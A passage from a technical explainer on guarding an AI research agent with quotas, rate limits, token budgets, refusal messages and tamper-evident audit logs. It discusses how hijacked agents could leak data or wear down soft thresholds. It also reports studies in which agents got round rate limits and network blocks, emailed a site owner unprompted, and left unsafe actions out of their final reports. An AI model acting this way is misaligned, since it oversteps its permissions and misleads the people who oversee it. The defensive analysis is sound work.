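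Restarts are also more dangerous for quotas than for rate limits. If a gateway keeps its counts only in memory, a restart refills a token bucket, which lets through at most 20 extra searches. The restart also resets quota counts to zero, which gives every open session another 100 searches. An attacker who found a way to crash the gateway could do this repeatedly, so the gateway should save quota counts to disk or a database before it lets each call through.

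## How can a quota stop abuse without stopping long legitimate sessions?

A thorough employee and a thief may make the same number of searches, so no single cap separates them, and a gateway that counts every call correctly can still cut off honest work. But an operator can measure how long honest sessions run before choosing a cap, and can give long sessions a way to continue that a malicious web page can't trigger.

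### How long honest sessions run

Among agents whose use has been measured, Microsoft's Deep Research agent is the most similar to the research assistant. It answers questions by repeatedly calling models and searching company data. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) covers eight days of its use in June 2026.

Most other evidence comes from coding agents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions that open-source developers chose to share, and *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of agents that GitHub runs on public projects. Outside software, *Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes a workshop in which scientific curators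 used an agent.

The table gives tool calls per session, except for Deep Research, where the researchers counted calls to the model. Only 1% of sessions exceed the 99th percentile.

| Agents | Sessions | Median | Average | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, Arya and colleagues | 691,293 | 13 | 25 | 160 |
| Coding, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues | 4,265 | 25 | 101 | 1,438 |
| Coding, Baumann and colleagues | almost 18,000 | – | about 110 | – |
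| Coding, Richards and colleagues | 635,886 | – | 46 | – |
| Curators, *Agents for Everyone* | 153 | – | 38 | – |

A few very long sessions pull the averages far above the medians. The figures also depend on what counts as a session. Richards and colleagues count each run of the agent, while the other two coding studies count a whole conversation, which may include many runs.

These totals cover all of an agent's tools, and a quota of 100 calls per tool is looser because each tool accounts for only part of the total. Web searches and fetches made up only 0.3% of the tool calls in Baumann and colleagues' data, or fewer than one for every two sessions. A quota of 100 web searches would almost never interrupt those agents, though some of their command-line calls also reached the internet. The same quota on command-line calls, which made up more than 45% of the total, would interrupt many of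 the longer sessions.

Sessions can also stay open for a long time with little activity. In the data from Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, the median session lasted about five minutes, but one in a hundred lasted more than 206 hours. Waiting for the user took up 92% of the total time.

Agents work alone for much shorter stretches. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically worked on an instruction for about 45 seconds before handing control back. The 99.9th percentile of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Baumann and colleagues put the same percentile at 55 minutes for January to September 2026.

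Tests such as those of METR, a research organisation that rates agents by how long their tasks would take a person, give much longer figures. Baumann and colleagues cite reports that agents succeed on half of the coding tasks that take people 12 hours. That figure measures the difficulty of the tasks agents can finish. An agent may need far less time than a person, so the figure is little help in setting a quota.

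A quota designed for one employee's question can't be set sensibly for a much larger job, so an operator has to budget for that job separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory puts 10,000 agents to work on one research problem for several days. If each agent could make 100 calls per tool, together they could make a million calls to each tool. If they all shared one limit of 100 calls per tool, at least 99% of them would get no calls to a given tool.

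### What a higher cap gains and costs

Suppose the number of searches that honest sessions need follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most sessions are then short and a few are very long. Let the median, m, be 20 searches and the spread, σ, be 1.2. (Both are illustrative.) A cap of Q searches stops this share of honest sessions:

1 − Φ(ln(Q / m) / σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a cap of 100, ln(100 / 20) / 1.2 is about 1.34, and 9% of the curve lies above that point.

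The next table repeats the calculation for other caps. It also gives the share of honest searches that each cap would refuse, and the most data a session could leak through 120-character searches at 90 bytes per search.

| Cap on searches | Honest sessions stopped | Honest searches refused | Largest possible leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.3% | 39.8% | 4,500 bytes |
| 100 | 9.0% | 22.5% | 9,000 bytes |
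| 200 | 2.8% | 10.2% | 18,000 bytes |
| 400 | 0.6% | 3.6% | 36,000 bytes |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 90,000 bytes |

Raising the cap from 100 to 400 searches makes false stops about 14 times rarer but quadruples the possible leak. The share of sessions stopped understates how much the lower cap disrupts legitimate work, because the 9% of sessions that need more than 100 searches account for 44% of all honest searches. The lower cap therefore mainly affects the people who rely on the assistant most.

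The higher cap makes no difference to a thief who wants a password or a key, because one search can return either. It would help a thief copying the list of 10,000 email addresses, who would need seven sessions instead of 28. The earlier daily limit of 300 searches per employee would still spread the theft over ten days, so a daily limit per employee makes it safer to raise the session cap.

Measured sessions only partly match the example. Only 1% of Deep Research sessions made more than 160 model calls, so a cap of 400 would stop fewer than 1%. In the sessions that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded, the median was 25 tool calls, close to the example's 20, but 10% of sessions made more than 176 and 1% made more than 1,438. A cap of 400 across all tools would have stopped between 1% and 10% of them.

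A higher cap on page fetches also allows more expensive sessions. By the earlier formula for the model's bill, a session with 100 fetches would cost $39 at full price, and one with 400 would cost about $600 if the model could hold that much text.

Allowing more of the calls that carry little information makes room for long sessions while adding the least potential for leaks. If the fetch tool can open only one of ten listed search results, 300 extra fetches could leak about 125 bytes, which is less than two extra searches could leak. The company could raise the fetch quota to 400 and leave the search quota at 100.

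### Setting the cap from past sessions

An operator can set the cap at a high percentile of past sessions. At the 99th percentile, the cap will stop about 1% of legitimate sessions if usage stays the same. In the lognormal example, that cap is 326 searches. With 1,000 sessions a week, about ten would hit it.

The past sessions have to be complete. If the company has already been cutting sessions off at 100 searches, its records contain none longer than that, and the 99th percentile will be 100 however many searches employees needed. Chen and colleagues' *Bounded Autonomy* gives each part of a task a fixed token budget and treats an interrupted run only as a lower limit on what the work needed. A company without records of complete sessions could count searches for a few weeks before enforcing a cap.

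Usage records also go out of date. Anthropic's figure for the longest stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, so a cap based on the earlier months would soon have stopped far more sessions than intended. Heavy use is also ordinary now, with Claude Code users averaging 20 hours a week according to a later Anthropic study.

Very long sessions are rare, so estimating their length takes many records. In a set of 153 sessions, like the one from the curators' workshop, the top 1% is one or two sessions, so a single unusual one could change the cap a lot. An employee planning a theft could also raise the cap by running long, harmless sessions beforehand.

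Different kinds of work also need different caps. The 99th percentile was 160 model calls for Microsoft's Deep Research but only 52 for its ordinary workplace chat. A single cap for both would be too loose for the chat or too tight for the research.

### Taking the budget from the user's request

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, combine past sessions with what the user has asked for. Their system prepares a policy for each task and then checks every call against it:

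1. A language model reads the user's request and assigns it to a category of similar tasks.
2. The model extracts any limits that the user stated, such as who may receive an email, the most that one payment may be, or how many emails the agent may send.
3. The category supplies a list of permitted tools and three thresholds. These cover all tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs in that category.
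4. While the agent works, an ordinary program compares each call with these rules.

The model that prepares the policy receives the request before the agent reads any web pages, so text hidden in a page can't influence the limits.

The program blocks calls that break a stated limit or use a forbidden tool. If a call would exceed a threshold, the program only holds it, prompts the agent to check whether the user's request requires it, and raises the threshold by half. The agent can then propose the same call again. The program therefore occasionally pauses a long legitimate session instead of stopping it.

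A hijacked agent can get through the pauses too. If the threshold for searches started at 100 and rose by half after each pause, it would exceed 3,800 after nine pauses, enough for the 2,778 searches needed to leak the email list. An operator who wants a definite maximum has to set a fixed quota above the soft threshold.

Du and colleagues tested the system on four collections of tasks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent. On DTap, the hardest of these, the system cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, while success on harmless tasks hardly changed, from 80.7% to 80.4%. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 47% to 63% without the system.

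Counting calls accounted for only part of the drop in successful attacks. On the AgentDyn benchmark, the limits users had stated cut the rate of successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of permitted tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. The thresholds also reduced success on harmless tasks from 70.0% to 63.3%, though the benchmark is too small to show whether that drop was real. On DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds did not change the rate of successful attacks.

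The choice of percentile made little difference. The attack rate varied by at most 0.4 percentage points on each of the two sets of tasks the researchers checked, whether they set the threshold at the 80th percentile, the 95th or the highest value on record. Looser thresholds didn't improve success on harmless tasks either. This is probably because exceeding a threshold only pauses the session. The result may not hold for a quota that ends it.

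The researchers also let attackers refine their text over as many as 200 attempts per task. The best of these attacks succeeded on 15.7% of the telecom tasks. Every successful refined attack relied on altering the descriptions of the agent's tools, which the system trusts. When the researchers restored the correct descriptions before each run and repeated the attacks, the rate fell to 1.2%.

For the research assistant, the main weakness is that an employee's question rarely indicates how many searches it will take. "Which makers of this part have had recalls?" might take five searches or 300. The budget then depends entirely on the question's category, so the system needs a representative history for each category. A request that fits no category gets every available tool and the highest thresholds of any category, so the most unusual requests are restricted the least.

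### Renewing the quota as the work advances

A session may be long because the employee keeps giving the agent new instructions. A quota that restarts with each instruction allows for this. In the data from Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 99% of instructions took no more than 113 tool calls, while the 99th percentile for whole sessions was 1,438. A quota of 113 calls per instruction would have interrupted 1% of instructions, and a hijacked agent could have made at most 113 calls before a person gave the next instruction.

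A web page can't renew this quota if the gateway learns of new instructions directly from the company's chat program. A dishonest employee can renew it by typing "continue", so each employee also needs an overall limit. The quota also doesn't help an agent that works through one long instruction overnight, and the median session in that study contained only one instruction.

For unattended work, an operator could release more of the budget whenever the agent finishes part of the task. Something other than the agent has to confirm that the part is finished, because a hijacked model could falsely claim progress. Chen and colleagues built such a system to stop attacks that run up an agent's token bill.

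Before the agent starts, a trusted program loads a fixed plan that divides the task into parts. For each part, the plan lists the permitted tools, the earlier parts it depends on, and a test for completion. The agent decides how to do each part but can't change the plan. When it finishes a part, the trusted program checks the business application's records, for example to see whether an order now has the right status. If the check succeeds, the program issues a certificate that allows dependent parts to begin. It also replaces the conversation so far with a short summary built by fixed rules, so old text doesn't pile up in the model's context.

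The researchers estimate each part's token budget, which the agent can't renew by restarting or replanning, from harmless training runs:

1. For each past task, they find the part that needed the most tokens.
2. They take the 95th percentile of these amounts across all the tasks.
3. They repeat the estimate with some tasks left out, measure how far those tasks differed from it, and adjust the figure accordingly.
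4. At run time, each part gets the adjusted figure, or the maximum cost of its first request if that is larger, plus 2%.

The adjustment is meant to leave room for unusually demanding tasks. The formula needs at least 19 past tasks to produce a figure at the researchers' settings.

If a part runs out of tokens, gets stuck in a loop or hits a temporary fault, the program can try to rescue it with tokens from a separate recovery pool. The pool holds 10% of the tokens for the whole run, allows at most three attempts, and never refills. Before each attempt, the program confirms which actions took place, so the agent doesn't repeat a payment. It then gives the agent a fresh context built from confirmed facts. An attacker who causes repeated failures can use up the pool but can't get a new budget.

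The main test covered 127 tasks in five domains: airline, retail, telecom, banking and a small mock domain. Chen and colleagues compared their system with an agent that followed the same plans without budgets, certificates or recovery. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both completed 76% of ordinary tasks, and their token use differed by only 0.2%. Airline success rose from 90% to 100%, a difference of only two tasks out of 20, while retail success fell from 69% to 64%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rose from 83% to 86%.

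The researchers then attacked the agents with text that stayed in the context, with a single oversized tool result, and with false timeout errors. The table shows the results with Qwen. The columns for the heaviest attack compare the agent without and with the system. The last two columns compare the full system with a version without the recovery pool, averaged over all attack strengths.

| Attack | Tokens, heaviest attack | Tasks completed, heaviest attack | Completed without recovery | Completed with recovery |
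|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that stays in the context | down 22.5% | 57% to 43% | 21% | 58% |
| Oversized result | down 76.9% | down 3 points | 23% | 64% |
| False timeout errors | down 5.1% | 43% to 48% | 31% | 55% |

The budgets worked best against the oversized result, where the unprotected agent used about 913,000 tokens. Against text that stayed in the context, they saved fewer tokens and prevented more tasks from finishing. Without recovery, the agent completed less than a third of the tasks under each attack, so a strict budget alone would have let attackers stop most of the work. The recovery pool raised the completion rate by 24 to 41 percentage points, and the agent used less than 40% of the pool on average.

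The guarantee on total tokens holds only if nobody has compromised the trusted program, the gateway or the records that it checks. Every call must go through the gateway. Before sending each request, the gateway must be able to work out the most tokens that request can use. The business application must also have reliable records of whether each part is complete.

The larger obstacle for the research assistant is that its work is hard to plan in advance. An airline can define the steps for changing a booking beforehand, and its database can confirm the change. An employee who asks about recalls may not know which suppliers matter until the assistant has read several pages, and no database can confirm that the search was thorough. The company could require a source for each supplier before allowing more searches, but a hijacked model could supply a source without doing useful work.

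The test also didn't measure the downsides of requiring a plan, because both agents had one. Each run was limited to 35 minutes and 100 model calls, so the results don't show how the budgets would affect very long sessions.

### Asking a person for more

Once a session reaches the cap, the company could require an employee to approve each further block of 100 searches. In the lognormal example, 100 honest sessions would produce about 15 requests for approval, compared with about 4,100 if employees had to approve every search. With so few requests, an employee has a better chance of reading each one properly.

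The approval request has to include useful information. Du and colleagues suggest showing the user which rule the agent triggered and how much it has used. For the research assistant, the gateway could list the latest searches, the sites visited and the number of private records read. It should take these from its own logs rather than ask the model, because a hijacked model could write a convincing excuse. The employee's answer should also go straight to the gateway, so the model can't fake an approval.

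People may take a long time to answer an approval request. In the sessions that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded, the agent's median wait for its user's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes and one in a hundred lasted nearly 14 hours. An approval request at 2 a.m. could stop an overnight job until the morning. The gateway can reduce the delay by asking early, for example after the agent has used 80 of its 100 searches, and letting it use the remaining 20 while it waits. If the employee knows a job will be long, the company could approve a larger fixed quota before it starts.

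An employee who is stealing data will approve every extension. The company can let employees extend their own web search quotas, up to the daily limit, and send requests for additional private documents to a manager or the documents' owner. This gives the reviewer more work, and the reviewer may know little about the task and approve requests out of habit.

### Saving the work and showing what remains

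Stopping a legitimate session does less harm if the employee doesn't lose the work. For example, the agent's program can save a checkpoint after each supplier with the findings, their sources and any open questions. If the session reaches its quota, the employee can read the partial answer and continue later.

Resuming from a checkpoint must not reset a session's quota. Otherwise a thief could get another 100 searches just by stopping and resuming. The gateway should keep the original session's count when work resumes, and grant additional searches only after an approved extension or at the start of a new period.

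Saving the full conversation can also preserve an attack, because a model that rereads the conversation also rereads any hidden instructions in it. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this risk by rebuilding the context from confirmed facts. The research assistant could save short findings and links instead of whole pages. But a hijacked model may have written false findings, so someone should check them against the sources before relying on them.

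Resuming costs money as well. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues found that most failures to reuse cached text came after the agent had waited for its user, because providers keep that text for only a limited time. If the research assistant resumed with the 255,000 tokens from the earlier session of 100 page fetches, reading them would cost about 77 cents at full price, or about 8 cents from the cache. Resuming from a short summary instead would avoid most of this cost.

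The gateway can also help an agent finish legitimate work within its quota by adding a line to each result, such as "12 of 100 searches left". The agent could then check the most important suppliers first and stop rewording searches that have already failed. Each subagent needs to see its own share, so that ten of them don't all plan to use the same 12 searches.

Telling the agent how many searches it has left helps only sessions that would otherwise waste some. If a question needs 300 searches, an agent that knows it has few left may give a thin answer without saying that it skipped anything. The agent's program can ask it to list what it didn't check, so that the employee can decide whether to request more searches. A hijacked agent could use the same number to plan a leak, but the earlier limits on leakage are already based on an attacker who uses every call, so they don't rise.

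## What does an agent do when a limit refuses it?

When a gateway or website refuses a call, an agent should wait and try again, answer from what it has already read, or stop and tell its user what it couldn't check. Many agents instead try to get around the refusal. In a large 2026 test, agents did something unsafe in almost two-thirds of the runs that hit an ordinary error, such as a missing file or a 429 response.

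### Waiting and trying again

Waiting helps only with a rate limit. Once the research assistant has used all 100 searches in its quota, it should write its answer from the pages it has and list the suppliers it didn't check.

The program that runs an agent often handles the waiting. In *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), which tests agents on financial research, this program resends a refused request up to eight times. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a program that tries to prevent refusals by checking the remaining allowance in the model provider's headers and pausing the agents when little is left.

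The usual way to space out retries is exponential backoff, in which the longest possible delay doubles after each failure. AWS's *Retry behavior*, which documents the software that customers use to call Amazon's cloud services, gives this formula for the delay in seconds:

random(0, 1) × min(20, b × 2^k)

Here random(0, 1) is a random number between 0 and 1, k is the number of retries so far, and b is one second after a rate-limit refusal. The delay is at most one second before the first retry, two before the second and four before the third, and never more than 20. By default the software stops after two retries, whose delays total 1.5 seconds on average. AWS planned to make this the standard behaviour in November 2026.

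Under the same formula, eight retries would take about 45 seconds on average. That is too short for a limit that resets every hour, so a client also needs to obey the Retry-After header. The search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not obey it in the tests described earlier.

### How retries overload a service again

Suppose a service that can handle 100 requests a second refuses 1,000 agents at once. If every agent waits one second, all 1,000 requests arrive together again. The service accepts 100, and the other 900 agents retry together two seconds later. Random delays break up these bursts, but they don't reduce the total. With AWS's default of two retries, every retry arrives within three seconds. The service can handle only 300 requests in that time, so at least 700 agents still fail.

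*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, simulates 100 requests switching at once to a provider that accepts 15 a minute. Even if the requests were perfectly spaced, the provider would need almost seven minutes to serve them all. Google had a similar problem during an outage in June 2025, when programs overloaded a shared database as they restarted. According to Google's incident report, reposted by the software company Ventrata, this happened because the programs lacked randomised backoff. Recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in one large region.

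In *What is Backoff For?* (2022), Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, argues that backoff mostly postpones work. He explains that it reduces a long overload only if there are few clients and each waits for one request to finish before sending the next. An agent fits that description if it reads each result before choosing its next call, but not if it sends ten calls at once or starts ten subagents.

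In a long overload, retries can keep a service from recovering. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) sent requests to a model server at 60% of its capacity, except for a burst of less than two minutes at 2.7 times capacity. Without retries, normal service returned eight to nine minutes after the burst. When clients retried each timed-out request up to three times, the server delivered no responses to requests that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst. Each request could become four, which raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity.

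Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored the service, but many requests from the burst never got an answer. Attaching each retry to the attempt already running worked better, because the server didn't have to start again. Every request got an answer, though some came late. AWS's software also limits retries. It starts with 500 credits and uses five for each retry after a rate-limit refusal, so after 100 failed retries it reports errors immediately.

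*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) shows that retries also multiply when several programs in a chain each retry a failed request. If the model, the client and the gateway each try a search three times, the search company can receive 27 requests. The operator should let only one of them retry, preferably the client, which can wait without using tokens.

### When the model reads the refusal

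If the client passes a refusal on to the model, its wording can determine what the agent does next. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, examined error messages from 150 widely used tool servers. Thirty messages about rate limits suggested a next step. Twenty of those suggested waiting and retrying, but none of the 20 named the call to repeat.

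Five OpenAI models were then tested on 24 tasks in which a rate limit blocked one call. The models could use only each task's own tools and had no clock, terminal or browser.

| Text the agent received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds, then call the named tool again | 88% |

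When the message mentioned the limit but not which call to repeat, the models usually ended their turn. Stopping is a defensible response to a 429, but it leaves the user without an answer. The test also favoured agents that retried at once, because the blocked call worked again immediately. Against a real limit, a vague "Operation failed." could be the worst of the four messages, because it led many agents to repeat the request and gave no sign that they should slow down.

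A model without a clock can't wait a few seconds. It can only call the tool again or end its turn, so the client has to enforce the delay regardless of the refusal message's wording.

It also helps the model to know whether the failed call ran. A 429 normally means that it didn't, but after a timeout the tool may have done the work even though the reply was lost. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if there is proof that the first call never ran or a guarantee that the service will recognise the repeat. A duplicate search does little harm to the research assistant's work, but a duplicate payment would be a serious mistake.

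### Agents that look for another way in

Agents with more tools often keep going after a refusal. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing the data at a web address, and made each task fail in one of seven ordinary ways. The tests involved no attacker and no hidden text. They ran the agents in isolated containers, where a program intercepted web requests and returned the errors.

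They then used a language model to check each run for 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as reading unrelated private files, contacting strangers or getting round access controls. The table gives the share of runs with at least one behaviour of medium or high severity.

| Error | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| A website's rate limit (429) | 180 | 91.7% |
| A file that needs administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
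| A missing file | 180 | 80.6% |
| A file the agent has no permission to read | 180 | 80.0% |
| A missing web page (404) | 840 | 69.5% |
| A web page with the requested details missing | 180 | 14.4% |
| A program with a missing component | 180 | 10.6% |

Another 80 runs with Anthropic's Claude Code brought the total to 2,000, of which 1,297 (64.9%) were unsafe. That overall figure depends heavily on the mix of errors, since missing web pages account for over 40% of the runs. The rate-limit figure, the highest of the seven, is more relevant to the research assistant.

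The agents' final reports left out about half of the unsafe behaviours. Even when an unsafe action succeeded, the agent failed to mention it 41% of the time. An employee who reads only the final report could easily miss unsafe behaviour.

Jha and colleagues tested GPT-5 in four agent systems, the programs that give a model its tools and run its loop. Each system had 18 runs with the rate limit. GPT-5 made serious attempts to get round the refusal in 11 runs with Claw Code, 2 with OpenAI's Codex, 17 with HAL Generalist Agent and 14 with Magentic-One. But it made false or unsupported claims in 14 of the 18 Codex runs. *EDGE* (2026), which proposes repairs for errors in groups of agents, recommends that an agent that receives a 429 error wait, retry once, and then use a clear fallback without inventing results.

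A single normal retry doesn't count as evasion, but repeated retries do, so some of the agents counted may only have retried too often. The counts can also include plans that an agent never carried out. Other agents went much further. One had to report the main findings of a data file on a public website but kept getting 429 responses. It tried other ways to get the file, came across the site owner's résumé, and used the contact details to email the owner, through a simulated email tool, and ask for the data. It was still searching the owner's code repositories when its time ran out.

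The researchers applied the same grading to 406 successful runs without errors to check that they weren't penalising normal behaviour. They found two low-severity behaviours, one medium-severity and none high-severity, or 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 when there were errors. A second grading model agreed with the first 82% of the time about whether a run was unsafe, so the exact percentages are less certain than the difference between runs with and without errors.

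Jha and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what can go wrong, because their budget limited the number of runs, especially for models other than GPT-5, and each run had only one fixed type of error. A particular company's rate could still be much lower, because some of the tested agents had full access to a command line and file system, while the research assistant has three tools. The test did not include the strongest models released since then, though among OpenAI's models, getting round remote restrictions became more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

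The agents that Xu and Wu tested mostly gave up when they learned of a rate limit. These were newer models on different tasks, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. The agents also had no browser or terminal they could use to try anything else, and having few tools probably makes it much easier for an agent to stop.

### Stopping a run after a set number of steps

Runs with errors took two to three times as many steps as runs without them, and unsafe runs were even longer. Jha and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if they had stopped every run after a fixed number of steps.

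| Maximum steps | Unsafe runs prevented | Successful error-free runs cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 4.4% |

A cap of three steps would have prevented most of the unsafe runs, but it would also have cut off half of the successful ones. A cap of 20 would have allowed most of the honest work, but also almost all of the unsafe behaviour. The research assistant's quota of 100 calls per tool is looser than either cap, so it would do very little to prevent unsafe behaviour here.

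These were short tasks, and the agent systems don't all record steps in the same way, so a single cap for all of them is crude. A cap based on each task's normal length might do better. However, the results suggest about 80% of the unsafe runs went wrong within ten steps, which leaves little time for any cap to work. A fixed budget for recovering from errors, like the recovery pool described earlier, has the same weakness because it limits how long an agent can keep trying without restricting which actions it takes.

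### What a refusal can reveal

A refusal gives the agent information. Suppose hidden instructions make the research assistant request a document named after a possible takeover target, and the gateway refuses because the employee has no permission to read it. If the gateway replies differently when a document doesn't exist, the assistant can tell that the requested document exists. It could include that fact in its next web search.

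Chinaei calls this causality laundering. By repeating requests, an attacker could work out which documents exist and which the company protects. A filter that looks for stolen text in outgoing searches would miss the leak, because the agent never received any text to steal.

Chinaei's defence records every refused call, links it to the call that follows, and blocks that later call. Chinaei tested the defence on three hand-built attacks, one of which relied on a refusal. It blocked all three, while a simpler version that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none. The checks took less than a millisecond.

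The defence can miss an agent that makes several other calls before leaking what it learned. It can also block harmless calls, and Chinaei did not measure how often. Taken literally, the published rule is very strict because it counts each blocked call as a new refusal. If the research assistant went over its search quota, the rule could block its next page fetch just because of that, and then the call after it. An operator would do better to apply the rule only to calls that send data outside the company, and to exempt ordinary rate limits.

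A simpler precaution is to give the same reply for a document that doesn't exist and one that the employee may not read. If the gateway reports how many of the company's 2,000 shared daily searches remain, an agent in any session can also track how much everyone else is searching. The gateway could instead report only the session's own count.

### What the refusal should say and when to end the session

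For each kind of refusal, the operator has to decide what the model needs to know and whether the session can safely continue. The company in the example could use these rules:

| Reason for refusal | What the message should contain | What happens to the session |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The call didn't run, how long to wait, and which call to repeat | The client waits and resends the call |
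| Quota used up | Waiting won't help, and the answer should list what is unchecked | The agent writes its answer or asks the user for more searches |
| Missing or forbidden document | The same short reply for both | It continues, but the gateway counts these refusals |
| Forbidden website or tool | The restriction covers every route | It pauses for a person if the agent tries again |
| A clear attempt to get round a refusal | The session has ended | It ends, and the employee receives the list of calls |

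Ending the session after one clear attempt to get around a limit is justified because more attempts often follow. In the tests by Jha and colleagues, unsafe runs averaged two unsafe behaviours each. But an agent that looks for another public copy of a recall notice after a refusal may be doing its job properly, so in doubtful cases pausing the session is better than ending it wrongly.

The agent's program also has to accept "I reached the limit" as a valid way to finish. Claude Code has a mode that keeps the agent working until it meets a goal. In 40 runs with this mode on, Jha and colleagues recorded 52 unsafe behaviours of medium or high severity, compared with 39 in 40 runs without it. In one run, the agent stopped at a network block and wrote down what it had found. The goal mode then prompted it to continue, and it got round the block.

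A clear refusal message helps an agent behave well but can't force it to. Models also tend to follow steps suggested in error messages, so a hostile tool server could attach a harmful instruction to a fake refusal. The gateway could remove suggested steps from outside servers' errors and add its own. Xu and Wu found that a small model could remove them cheaply with a one-sentence prompt. For rate limits, however, the gateway would have to add back the name of the call to repeat, or most agents would stop.

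### One limit for every route

Many agents respond to a refusal by trying another route, so the gateway should count calls by the data they reach as well as by the tool they use. If an agent can read the company's documents through both document search and internal web pages, both routes should share one limit on records. Otherwise, an agent that has used up its document searches can keep reading the documents through the page-fetch tool.

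The same applies when a website sends a 429 response. The gateway should hold all requests to that site until the waiting time is over, whichever tool, subagent or employee's session they come from. The website may treat the whole company as one visitor, so a request from a colleague's session would add to the same load.

A gateway can't recognise every copy of a page on the open web. But the company controls every copy of its private documents, so it can find the other routes to a document and either close them or count the requests made through them.

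## What should an audit log record, and how can it be trusted?

An audit log should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct a session, including the calls that the gateway refused. A list of tools and times isn't enough. An investigator also needs reason to believe that nobody has altered the log and that no calls are missing from it, which is harder to establish.

### One complete entry

When the research assistant makes its 38th web search, through a subagent, the gateway could write the entry below. All the values are invented.

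| Field | Value | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 | A gap in the numbers reveals a deleted entry |
| Call identifier | c-9f27 | Matches the call to retries and to other companies' records |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:14:07.412 UTC | Puts calls from several systems in order |
| Session | s-7731-4 | Groups the subagent's calls |
| Parent session | s-7731 | Connects the subagent to the employee's question |
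| User | Employee 2086 | Shows whose access rights applied |
| Agent version | Research assistant 3.2 | Identifies the model and its instructions |
| Tool | Web search, version 12 | Identifies the arguments the tool accepted |
| Arguments | "battery connector recall 2026" | Shows what left the company |
| Size sent | 29 bytes | Adds up to the session's outgoing data |
| Decision | Allowed | Separates calls that ran from attempts |
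| Rule | 100 web searches per parent session | Explains the decision |
| Quota left | 62 searches | Shows whether the gateway counted correctly |
| Result | Success, 10 records, 6,140 bytes | Shows how much data came in |
| Result hash | b81e…2c04 | Identifies the exact text the tool returned |
| Cost | $0.01 | Explains the bill |
| Previous entry's hash | 5fa0…91d7 | Fixes the entry's place in the log |
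| This entry's hash | c36e…7ab8 | Reveals later changes to the entry |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Changing one letter of the text changes the code, so an investigator can use the result hash to check whether a saved copy is exactly what the tool returned.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends that an audit log record the versions of the model, its tools and its controls. Otherwise, nobody can show that the agent in the log is the one the company documented.

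Some log formats leave out the arguments, the field an investigator needs most. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the assistant searched the web, but not what it sent to the search company.

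The gateway should also write a short entry with the arguments and its decision before it forwards the search. If it wrote only when the result arrived, a crash during the search would leave no record of the text already sent outside the company.

### Refused calls and the agent's own account

An audit log should record refused calls as well as successful ones, because refusals can reveal an attack. Suppose hidden instructions make the assistant request 30 documents that the employee isn't allowed to read. If the gateway refuses all 30, a log of only successful calls would omit the most suspicious part of the session. The company also needs a record of refusals to judge its quotas, because they show which sessions hit the cap and what the assistant was still trying to find. Each refusal's entry should include the message the agent received, since its wording may have affected what the agent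 did next.

Some refusals happen before a call reaches the gateway. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the records that agents' own programs write about their runs. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three at once, the program refused them and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the model's message nor its own refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record lacked calls the model had made, either for this reason or because the program had rejected an argument. A gateway between the program and its tools would have missed these calls too, so an operator also needs a record of the messages between the program and the model.

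The agent's final answer is an even weaker record, because agents often leave out their unsafe behaviour, as they did in tests by Jha and colleagues.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records, for example by turning a failed test into a passed one, and asked AI models and people whether each version was genuine. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals by majority verdict.

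Approvals also need an independent record. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one. The log entry shows only that the chat program recorded a confirmation under that user's account. When an employee approves another 100 searches, the gateway should keep its own record of the approval, including the session and the number of searches it covers.

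### A hash chain over three entries

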